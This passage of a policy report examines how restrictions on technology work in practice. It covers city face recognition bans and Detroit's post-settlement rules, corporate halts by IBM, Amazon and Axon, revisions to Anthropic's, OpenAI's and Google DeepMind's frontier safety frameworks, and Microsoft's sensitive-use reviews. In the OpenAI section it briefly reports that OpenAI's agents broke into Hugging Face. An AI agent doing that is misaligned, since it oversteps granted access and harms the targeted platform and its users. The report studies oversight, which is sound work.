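A few researchers have tried to measure how bans affect crime. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, compared changes in crime between Massachusetts municipalities that banned face recognition and places that did not. Eight municipalities in the state passed bans between June 2019 and December 2021. The thesis found no statistically significant effect on most crimes. Property damage tended to rise after a ban, while vehicle theft fell. There is no obvious reason a ban would reduce vehicle theft, so some of these results may be due to chance.

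Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, looked instead at clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve. They found that these rates fell significantly after full bans, with similar effects across races and genders. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), which covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, links adoption of the technology to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, without greater racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. But Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found greater racial disparity in arrests where police used the technology.

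Large effects on crime would be surprising, given how rarely some police forces record using facial recognition. Detroit's 115 requests in 2020 produced about 69 possible matches, in a city with more than 10,000 violent crimes that year. If each match had solved a violent crime that police could not have solved otherwise, the clearance rate for violent crime would have risen by less than one percentage point. A large change would therefore mean that police use facial recognition much more than they record, as they did in New Orleans, or that something else explains much of the change.

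A fall in solved crimes after a ban could have other causes, such as officers leaving. Many bans date from 2020, when the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder also affected policing. Austin's council passed its ban in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. Repeals are no easier to interpret. New Orleans lifted its ban when its murder rate was unusually high, and such a rate is likely to fall whatever the police do.

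### Approval ordinances

Other cities regulate how police acquire surveillance tools of all kinds. Under a typical "community control" ordinance, the police write a report on a tool's likely effects and a policy for using it. The city council then holds a public hearing and votes. If it approves the tool, the police report on its use each year. New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills, Cities and States Take up* describes the aim as a democratic process for acquiring and using surveillance technology. Council approval is a process requirement, but unlike an internal ethics review, it gives the final decision to people outside the police department.

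There appears to be no good national count of how many requests councils approve, change or refuse, so it is hard to say whether they are strict or merely slow.

San Francisco's experience suggests that the reporting duty can be worthwhile. The police disclosed the five forbidden searches in a report, along with the kinds of crime and the outside agencies involved, but did not say whether anyone was punished. Without the reporting duty, the public might know as little about San Francisco as it did about Austin before the Post obtained the emails.

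Approval requirements can also be repealed. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use some surveillance tools without first getting the Board of Supervisors' approval. Kennedy (2024) reported that these included face recognition, but MacMillan, also writing after the vote, described the city's face recognition ban as still in force. The ban apparently survived the vote that loosened the approval process.

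Milwaukee police did not need anyone's approval to use face recognition. At a February 2026 hearing on a long-awaited draft policy, the city's Fire and Police Commission learned that the police had kept using the technology while drafting it. The police chief said he had been "slow walking" the policy to gather more views. The commission could do little because the state legislature had taken away its power to set police policy, according to Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026).

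It was also unclear how often the police had used facial recognition. The department told the ACLU of Wisconsin that it did not track requests in individual investigations, and its log went back only to 2024. A search found 196,688 department emails from 2020 to 2025 that contained the words "facial recognition". The ACLU then looked at 16 cases that the police had cited to city commissions, presumably as successes, and found that the police reports for a handful of them didn't mention facial recognition.

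Milwaukee's police chief banned facial recognition less than 24 hours after the hearing. He also dropped a plan to get permanent access to it from a company that wanted 2.5 million jail photographs in return. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that his department called the ban a "moratorium" and said it would last until a policy was ready, so the chief can end it himself. The ban was still in place in September, though earlier searches were still causing disputes in court cases, as Blake reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* (2026).

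This limit came after a period with almost no rules. The public hearing seems to have served the purpose of an approval ordinance, but only after the police had been using the tool for years. Anchorage followed a more orderly process in November 2026, when its assembly approved reporting and oversight requirements for police surveillance tools, including drones and AI programs.

### Detroit's rules on using a match

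Detroit's police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a specific policy. In 2019 the civilian Board of Police Commissioners approved one that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, prohibited live surveillance, and barred arrests based on a match alone.

The rule that a match could not be the "sole" basis for an arrest had a serious weakness. Suppose the software searches half a million mugshots and finds the man who most resembles a thief on a blurry video. A detective shows a witness his photograph with five others, and the witness picks him because he looks most like the thief. The match is no longer the only basis for an arrest, but the man may still be innocent. The witness's identification adds little to the match because the software had already chosen him for his resemblance to the thief.

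Something very similar happened to Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested over a 2018 theft of watches. The person who picked him from the photographs had seen the theft only on video, according to BridgeDetroit. In February 2023, more than three years after the board approved its policy, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. No witness had described a pregnant carjacker. The police chief said the software had worked properly and blamed the detective's handling of the photo lineup, Biometric Update reported.

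In most of the known wrongful arrests across the country, police had been told that a facial recognition match was only a lead, according to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland. An officer who also has a witness can still sincerely believe that the investigation has moved beyond that lead.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the new directive. Some of it consists of fixed lines. Officers may not run face recognition on live or recorded video, though they may search a still frame. They may not use it on mobile devices or to assess anyone's immigration status. For searches that are allowed, the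 directive sets out what has to happen between a match and an arrest:

1. Two examiners and a supervisor sign off on the match.
2. The detective finds reliable, independent evidence linking the person to the crime. Without it, there can be no photo lineup.
3. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the photographs to an eyewitness one at a time. The lineup may not include the picture that the software found.
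4. If the witness picks the suspect, the detective still needs evidence beyond the match and the lineup.
5. Two commanding officers approve the arrest or the warrant request in writing.

Detroit turned a vague instruction to treat matches as leads into specific conditions, which is how Schuett and colleagues hoped AI rules would develop. The settlement also makes these conditions unusually hard to remove. The city may not propose weakening them for four years, even to its own police board, and a federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

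Detroit police then used facial recognition far less, running 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The department said the 2025 total was 91 percent lower than the 2023 total, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. It credited the new rules for the drop, and an ACLU lawyer told BridgeDetroit that the rules were having the "intended impact".

But the rules can't have caused the whole decline. The police board approved them at the end of May 2024, and the department began applying them that August. At the previous year's rate, police would have run about 40 searches before the vote, but they ran only 28 in all of 2024. Use had evidently begun to fall before the vote, perhaps because of the publicity and the lawsuit that followed Woodruff's arrest.

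No wrongful arrest from a Detroit search under the new rules appears to have become public. LaDonna Crutchfield has sued over her arrest in January 2024, before the settlement, and says officers told her face recognition had matched her. The police say they found her through a partial number plate and did not use the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest*.

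The absence of new cases is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work. If Detroit ran about 100 searches a year from 2019 to 2023, its three known misidentifications amount to one for roughly every 170 searches. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would lead to about 0.2 wrongful arrests on average, even without better rules, so the fall in use is enough to explain the result. The explanation may not matter much to residents, since running fewer searches also reduces the risk of wrongful arrest.

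Detroit also keeps better records than most cities. The Detroit Police Department reports to the board every week, and its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for late January listed no searches that violated the policy, though the department counts its own violations. The department says it has finished the audit of past cases that the settlement required, but by spring 2026 it had not given BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. It also has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction.

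### Comparing the cities

| City | Rule | Known use | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ban since 2019 | 5 outside searches | Police report to the supervisors |
| Austin | Ban since 2020, with an emergency exception | At least 13 outside searches | Emails obtained by journalists |
| New Orleans | Ban from 2020, limited use since 2022 | 13 searches in nine months, plus two years of live alerts | Official report for the searches, press investigation for the alerts |
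| Detroit | Use policy since 2019, stricter since 2024 | 115 requests in 2020, 9 searches in 2025 | Reports to the police board |
| Milwaukee | No policy until the chief's ban in 2026 | Unknown | Questions at a public hearing |

San Francisco's five searches were violations and Detroit's nine were permitted uses, so the two figures are not directly comparable. An officer in Austin who emails a neighbouring force to ask for a search is evading the rules. In a city without a ban, the same email would be nothing unusual, and reporters would have no reason to count such requests. Bans therefore seem to be broken or evaded more often than looser rules partly because more conduct counts as a breach under a ban.

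Cities also chose their own rules. A council that bans face recognition probably has voters who distrust it, and perhaps police who weren't using it much. Detroit's unusual rules came from a lawsuit, and its police were also under unusual scrutiny.

With those cautions, Detroit's results suggest that police can be restrained without a ban. Its conditional limits reduced recorded use to nine searches a year while leaving officers a legal way to search when they thought they needed to. The rules include fixed prohibitions, specify what evidence an arrest requires, and can be enforced by a judge, which makes them much stronger than a general promise to use the technology responsibly. Milwaukee's police, who intended to write a policy but had not done so, can't say how often they used facial recognition.

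### IBM and Amazon

Companies can limit police use of face recognition by refusing to supply it. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, and Microsoft made a similar promise that week. Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in 2021.

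Both promises had exceptions. Amazon still let organisations use Rekognition to look for missing children and trafficking victims. IBM's promise covered only "general purpose" software, and in 2023 the company won a contract to supply the British government with a biometric system that includes photograph matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. That may be a fair reading of the promise, but it would have surprised many people who welcomed the announcement in 2020.

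Little evidence suggests that these halts kept face recognition away from American police. When several other companies are willing to sell, a large company's refusal mostly affects who gets the contract. Detroit had bought its software from DataWorks Plus, and police in Leander used Clearview AI.

### Axon's pause

Axon's refusal could have more effect because the company is the leading maker of police body cameras. In 2019 its AI ethics board, a group of outside advisers, concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for these cameras. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns", and the company did not add it to its cameras. This is one of the better examples of a flexible process stopping a product, since customers wanted the feature and the board could not forbid it.

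Axon's refusal was never permanent. The company kept researching the technology, as EFF noted, and Smith later summed up the decision as "not yet" in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025). This resembles a conditional limit that lifts when the technology is ready for responsible use, but Axon decides when that is. Most members of the board that gave the original advice had resigned in 2022 over Axon's plan to put Tasers on drones, so that board could no longer object from inside the company.

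In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Up to 50 officers took part, and the watchlist had about 7,000 people. According to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, the list included 6,341 people whom the police had flagged with a caution and others with outstanding warrants for serious crimes. During the test, the software ran in the background without alerting the officer wearing the camera. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) reports that the police and Axon said the system would delete images of people not on the list.

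Smith wrote that Axon was resuming its evaluation and still put "ethics before deployment". Revisiting a decision that was based on accuracy is reasonable because face recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, and a trial without alerts is a fairly cautious test. But Barry Friedman, who chaired the ethics board in 2019, told the Associated Press that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting, the Daily Herald reported. Accuracy was also only part of the problem, because some opponents most fear that cameras will identify everyone an officer walks past, and more accurate cameras are better at doing that.

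Edmonton's public process delayed the trial no more than Axon's private one did. The police said they had sent a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner. Her office said it arrived on the afternoon of the day they announced the trial, and that the trial might be over before she finished her review, according to an Edmonton Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. In the European Union, police would generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority before using live identification. Edmonton's police planned to finish the trial in December, but Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described it as under way in late April.

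## Frontier AI developers' promises to halt

Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras for the time being, but published no test for deciding when to reverse that decision. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have tried to write such tests in advance, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul the same month (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

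### How a framework works

When a developer promises to halt, it defines a dangerous capability, chooses tests that would show whether a model has it, and states which safeguards must exist before training or release continues. For example, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a threshold at models that could "significantly help" someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological or similar weapons. For such a model, the policy required a set of safeguards called ASL-3, which included protection against misuse and enough security to keep criminals from stealing the model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned.

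The tests have to give a warning before the model is dangerous. Anthropic (2023) originally promised to test a model whenever its "effective compute" (roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique) grew fourfold. It aimed to make the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute that worried it. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests would trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, and its next test would come at 396. It would fail that test while still well short of 600, so Anthropic could stop before the model became dangerous.

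A promise of this kind is a conditional limit, because the developer may train or release the model once the safeguard is in place. None of the three companies has said it will never build a model with a given capability. The promise becomes an open standard if the developer decides what counts as adequate protection only after seeing the model, and a process requirement if executives may proceed once they have written down their reasons.

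### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government policy, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the company's framework. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training until it either showed that the test had been too cautious or put the safeguards in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

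If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Any other change to the policy required the approval of Anthropic's board, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee the company.

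Anthropic first loosened the testing rules. In October 2024 it acknowledged that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one field around the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy allowed six months between full assessments instead of three, and dropped the fixed margin because the science of testing could not support a precise number. The promise to pause remained, but it became harder for outsiders to tell when it should apply.

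In May 2025 Anthropic still wrote that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", and that it would delete a model's weights as a last resort. But a footnote added a more important qualification. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

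Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave the company his deadline over its two military bans. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the strictest safeguards into the second group and wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It dropped its general promise to pause and said it would instead publish safety goals and grade itself on them. It would also publish a risk report every three to six months explaining why the benefits of its models justified the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. The board and the trust must also approve the report if its argument depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous.

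Anthropic replaced an existing conditional limit with a process requirement, though a narrower limit remained.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains two promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Both concern "highly capable" models, which can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

One requirement applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The other requirement applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must match their safety.

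Suppose instead that three companies are level, two of them careful and one careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not ahead and not every competitor is safe. The same is true if Anthropic can't find out how careful the others are, which it expects to be common. People who fear an AI race worry most about a close race against a careless rival, and in that case the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic. The company does say it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and since April the text has made clear that it remains free to do so.

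### Whether a lone pause reduces risk

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite, mainly that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finished, stronger models were available. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the protection it might need was beyond any single company, and it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers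 as "currently not possible".

The argument about competitors is sound within its limits, but Anthropic knew about it in 2023 and rejected it, arguing that such reasoning leads to a "race to the bottom". The argument also depends on a pause having no effect on anyone else. If a leading developer stopped and explained why, a government or a competitor might take the danger more seriously, and Anthropic originally hoped its thresholds would work this way. But a company that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold would struggle to persuade others to stop.

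In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replying on the forum LessWrong objected that the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was "massive". The critic is right about the 2023 text, whose emergency clause was far too narrow to cover ordinary commercial rivals. By May 2025 a footnote had made the employee's description fairly accurate, though few readers would have taken it for the main point.

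Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the revision the most significant update to the policy so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but gave it credit for doing so openly rather than quietly breaking them later. Anthropic revised the policy before its limits compelled the company to act. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out. It also wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

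### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical after taking safeguards into account. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and could keep developing one only if it scored high or below. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this scheme with two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

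The difference is smaller than it looks, because the earlier score already took safeguards into account and so always involved judgement. But a "high" risk score after safeguards no longer means that a model fails OpenAI's test. OpenAI now asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that is open to interpretation.

OpenAI also added a clause on competitors. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's footnote, but OpenAI decides whether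 it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and of a change that made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader criticism stated in its title.

Google DeepMind promised less from the start. Under its 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would either put development or release on hold or take other measures, such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it recommended its safeguards to the whole industry, but said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. An internal governance body decides whether the case for releasing a model is good enough. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could manipulate people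 on a large scale, a risk close to the one OpenAI had just demoted.

| Revision | Removed or weakened | Put in its place | Replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Three-month tests and a sixfold margin | Six-month assessments and a general case for safety | No, the promise to pause remained |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The promise to pause whenever safeguards fall behind | Risk reports, public goals, and delay in two situations | Yes |
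| OpenAI, April 2025 | The ban on releasing models that still scored above medium risk | Release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Yes, though the old score was also a judgement |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Commitments that did not depend on competitors | Commitments that may depend on them | No, but looser |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Nothing | A threshold for harmful manipulation | No, it added a conditional limit |

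All three companies now make some allowance for what the others do. This could support a high standard if everyone keeps to it, but one careless release could also give the rest a reason to relax their own standards.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but its policy required the safeguards because it could not rule out a crossing. Anthropic developed more accurate classifiers to comply.

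This is good evidence that a conditional limit can change a product. Anthropic described the expense as "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and had expected the security standard to require 5 to 10 percent of its staff. But Anthropic didn't have to give up the release, so the episode provides little evidence of what it would have done if the safeguards had not been ready.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by "sophisticated" insiders, a group that includes employees with standing access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that terrorists were more likely to get dangerous help by bypassing the public model's safeguards than by stealing the weights. That may be right, but a limit is less convincing if a company narrows it shortly before having to comply.

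### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations, mainly so they could repair their own systems. The company gave up wider sales of its best model for a time, though it does not appear to have published an estimate of the cost.

Anthropic's framework did not require a restricted release. Its table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Earlier versions gave cyberattacks more attention. In 2023 Anthropic required experts to test cybersecurity, among other subjects, before it released an ASL-3 model. In 2025 it listed cyber operations as a capability under "ongoing assessment", without a threshold, and said it would consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments", which are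 roughly equivalent to a restricted release.

Anthropic held back a model for reasons not covered by any limit in its policy, two months after giving up its general promise to pause. The case counts against the view that companies act cautiously only when a written rule requires it. It also shows a disadvantage of discretion for outsiders, who had no written condition they could use to predict the restriction or work out when it should end.

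### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

OpenAI has come closest to halting under a framework. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

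OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

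It is harder to say how much of this the framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as a requirement. But OpenAI had another reason to stop, because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It later wrote that the two-week pause followed that incident and was meant to secure its training systems. The halt was also only partial, since OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under the new controls.

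On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. In tests designed to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Other filters back up those refusals, and OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. Still, the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, and the people who wanted to release the model also decided that the safeguards were good enough.

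The pause weakens the case that these frameworks are empty. Coggins and colleagues may be right that OpenAI's text guarantees nothing, but the company did stop valuable work after a threshold in that text became relevant. Whether it would do so again is less certain, because OpenAI is already rewriting the framework as its models reach the top thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

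### Anthropic's threshold of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the July policy, it meets this threshold if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

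The threshold's loose wording favored caution in this case. If the policy had required Anthropic to measure a doubling first, the threshold would have applied later, perhaps too late to prepare. But the wording also gave the company considerable discretion over when to make the announcement.

As a result, the framework requires fairly little. Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report on such models that leaves out important information, and the two promises to delay apply if their conditions about competitors hold. It must also pursue its own plans, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development. Under the May 2025 policy, a model able to accelerate research dramatically would have needed, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Without it, Anthropic would have had to restrict the model and stop training others as capable. That policy concerned what an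 existing model could do, so a forecast might not have triggered it. Once such a model exists, though, the new framework mostly requires an explanation, where the old policy required a safeguard or a halt. No pause appears to have followed the November statement.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were divided on whether to set red lines for it. The interviewers defined red lines as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

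Field and colleagues describe a specification problem. A vague limit, such as "no autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure, but "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the actual risk, as a forecasting researcher put it. A similar problem arose in cybersecurity, where Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training and had to build a new test from 20 more recent flaws. A red line at 90 percent on the public test would have been clear, but it might have measured recall of leaked answers rather than the ability to build attacks.

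One participant thought that limits set too early could hold back useful work, while limits set too late would be "useless when you actually need them". Another expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. In 2024, for example, Anthropic downgraded a 2023 threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, after concluding that the abilities it had described did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. A researcher at a leading company thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare".

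A former researcher at one of these companies described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule can't distinguish a harmless breakthrough from a dangerous one, but it gives a manager with a launch date no room to argue for an exception.

Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. They suggested, for example, requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Anthropic's 2026 policy also moved toward more disclosure and fewer promises to stop. Disclosure can warn governments and competitors, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on the warning.

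The study is better evidence of why informed people disagree than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and Field and colleagues did not choose them at random. The questions also concerned automated research, which is unusually hard to define because ordinary programming tools already speed up research. Researchers might be more willing to accept a red line for something easier to recognise, such as publicly releasing a model that can design a new pathogen.

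## Microsoft's case-by-case review of sensitive uses

Frontier safety frameworks deal with a few extreme dangers, but most decisions about AI are more ordinary, such as whether to sell face recognition to a prison. Microsoft has sent such decisions to an internal review since 2019 and has described some of the projects it refused. Google never publicly linked its withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest to its ethics review. Microsoft's record should therefore show more clearly whether case-by-case judgement can restrain a large company.

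### How the review works

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is an internal rulebook for its product teams. The second version, released in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022), requires every team building an AI system to assess the system's likely impact, get the assessment approved before development starts, and update it at least once a year. The team also checks whether the system falls into either of two special categories.

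The first category is "restricted uses", which have limits that the company has set in advance. The Office of Responsible AI, the central team that runs the programme, defines these uses and updates the list from time to time, according to Microsoft's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Microsoft does not appear to publish the full list. If the company wants to deploy another firm's AI application for a restricted use, the deployment "cannot proceed".

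The second category is "sensitive uses", which the office reviews one at a time. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three triggers, any of which is enough if the use or misuse is foreseeable:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when software decides who gets priority for healthcare;
- significant physical or psychological injury;
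- a restriction of human rights, as when cameras in public spaces could discourage people from assembling.

A review begins when an employee submits a project. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who helps colleagues apply the rules, gathers the facts with the central office and the project team and looks to similar past cases for guidance. Courts use precedent in a similar way, but outsiders can't read Microsoft's earlier decisions. Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* explains that new or difficult cases go to the Sensitive Uses Working Group of the Aether Committee, an internal advisory body on AI ethics.

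Reviewers can add requirements, restrict who may buy a product, or turn a project down. The standard itself is less strict. Teams write many of their own release criteria, and a team that misses its criteria for human oversight must consult the reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". For example, if a team decides that 95 percent of operators should be able to spot a false alarm and only 80 percent do so in testing, it must write a plan, but the standard does not automatically stop the release.

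Nobody outside Microsoft has a veto. Its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a council of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. The council oversees the programme every quarter, and a committee of the board also hears from the programme's leaders. Microsoft doesn't describe a formal appeal, but executives this senior, including those responsible for sales, could presumably overrule a review.

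### What the numbers omit

The sensitive-use team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, almost a quarter of the total, arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30 percent of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous tools, and nearly 30 percent involved systems built for particular customers.

Microsoft did not give the share of cases that reviewers refused, changed or approved as submitted. A refusal rate of 1 percent would mean about 19 refusals, and 10 percent about 190, but only a handful are publicly known. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* did give a precise figure for the growth of the company's responsible AI community, which was 16.6 percent in the second half of 2023.

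A refusal rate would be an imperfect measure, because a good review may improve a project early enough that nobody has to refuse it. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* described the team's work as "hands-on counseling", which suggests that much of the job is giving advice. The 2026 edition gives two detailed examples. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, must get the user's permission before it sends or modifies anything, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records, went first to a limited group of American adults. These restrictions are sensible, but both products were released, and it is unclear which restrictions the teams would have adopted without a review.

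### Face recognition for police and prisons

Microsoft's best-known refusal was to a police force in California that wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers pulled over. Smith said in April 2019 that Microsoft declined because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so it would have led officers to hold innocent women and minorities more often. He added that Microsoft had refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the research group Freedom House rated "not free", but had agreed to supply it to an American prison.

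Microsoft has attributed the California decision to its sensitive-use review, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Microsoft's training module works through a very similar case, in which an employee submits proposals to use face recognition at traffic stops, at prison check-in and inside a prison.

The reviewers apparently distinguished between a patrol car, where the software might be used on any member of the public, and a prison, where the number of faces is small and the staff already know who should be there. A flexible review can make this distinction, while a ban on all sales to law enforcement or a rule allowing any lawful sale would have treated both cases the same way. The distinction is real, although people can reasonably disagree about the prison, since prisoners can't walk away from the camera.

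The evidence is also limited because Smith chose which refusals to talk about, at a time when Microsoft was asking governments to regulate face recognition and wanted to look responsible. All of these decisions date from the programme's earliest days, before most of the 1,900 submissions.

### From cases to general bans

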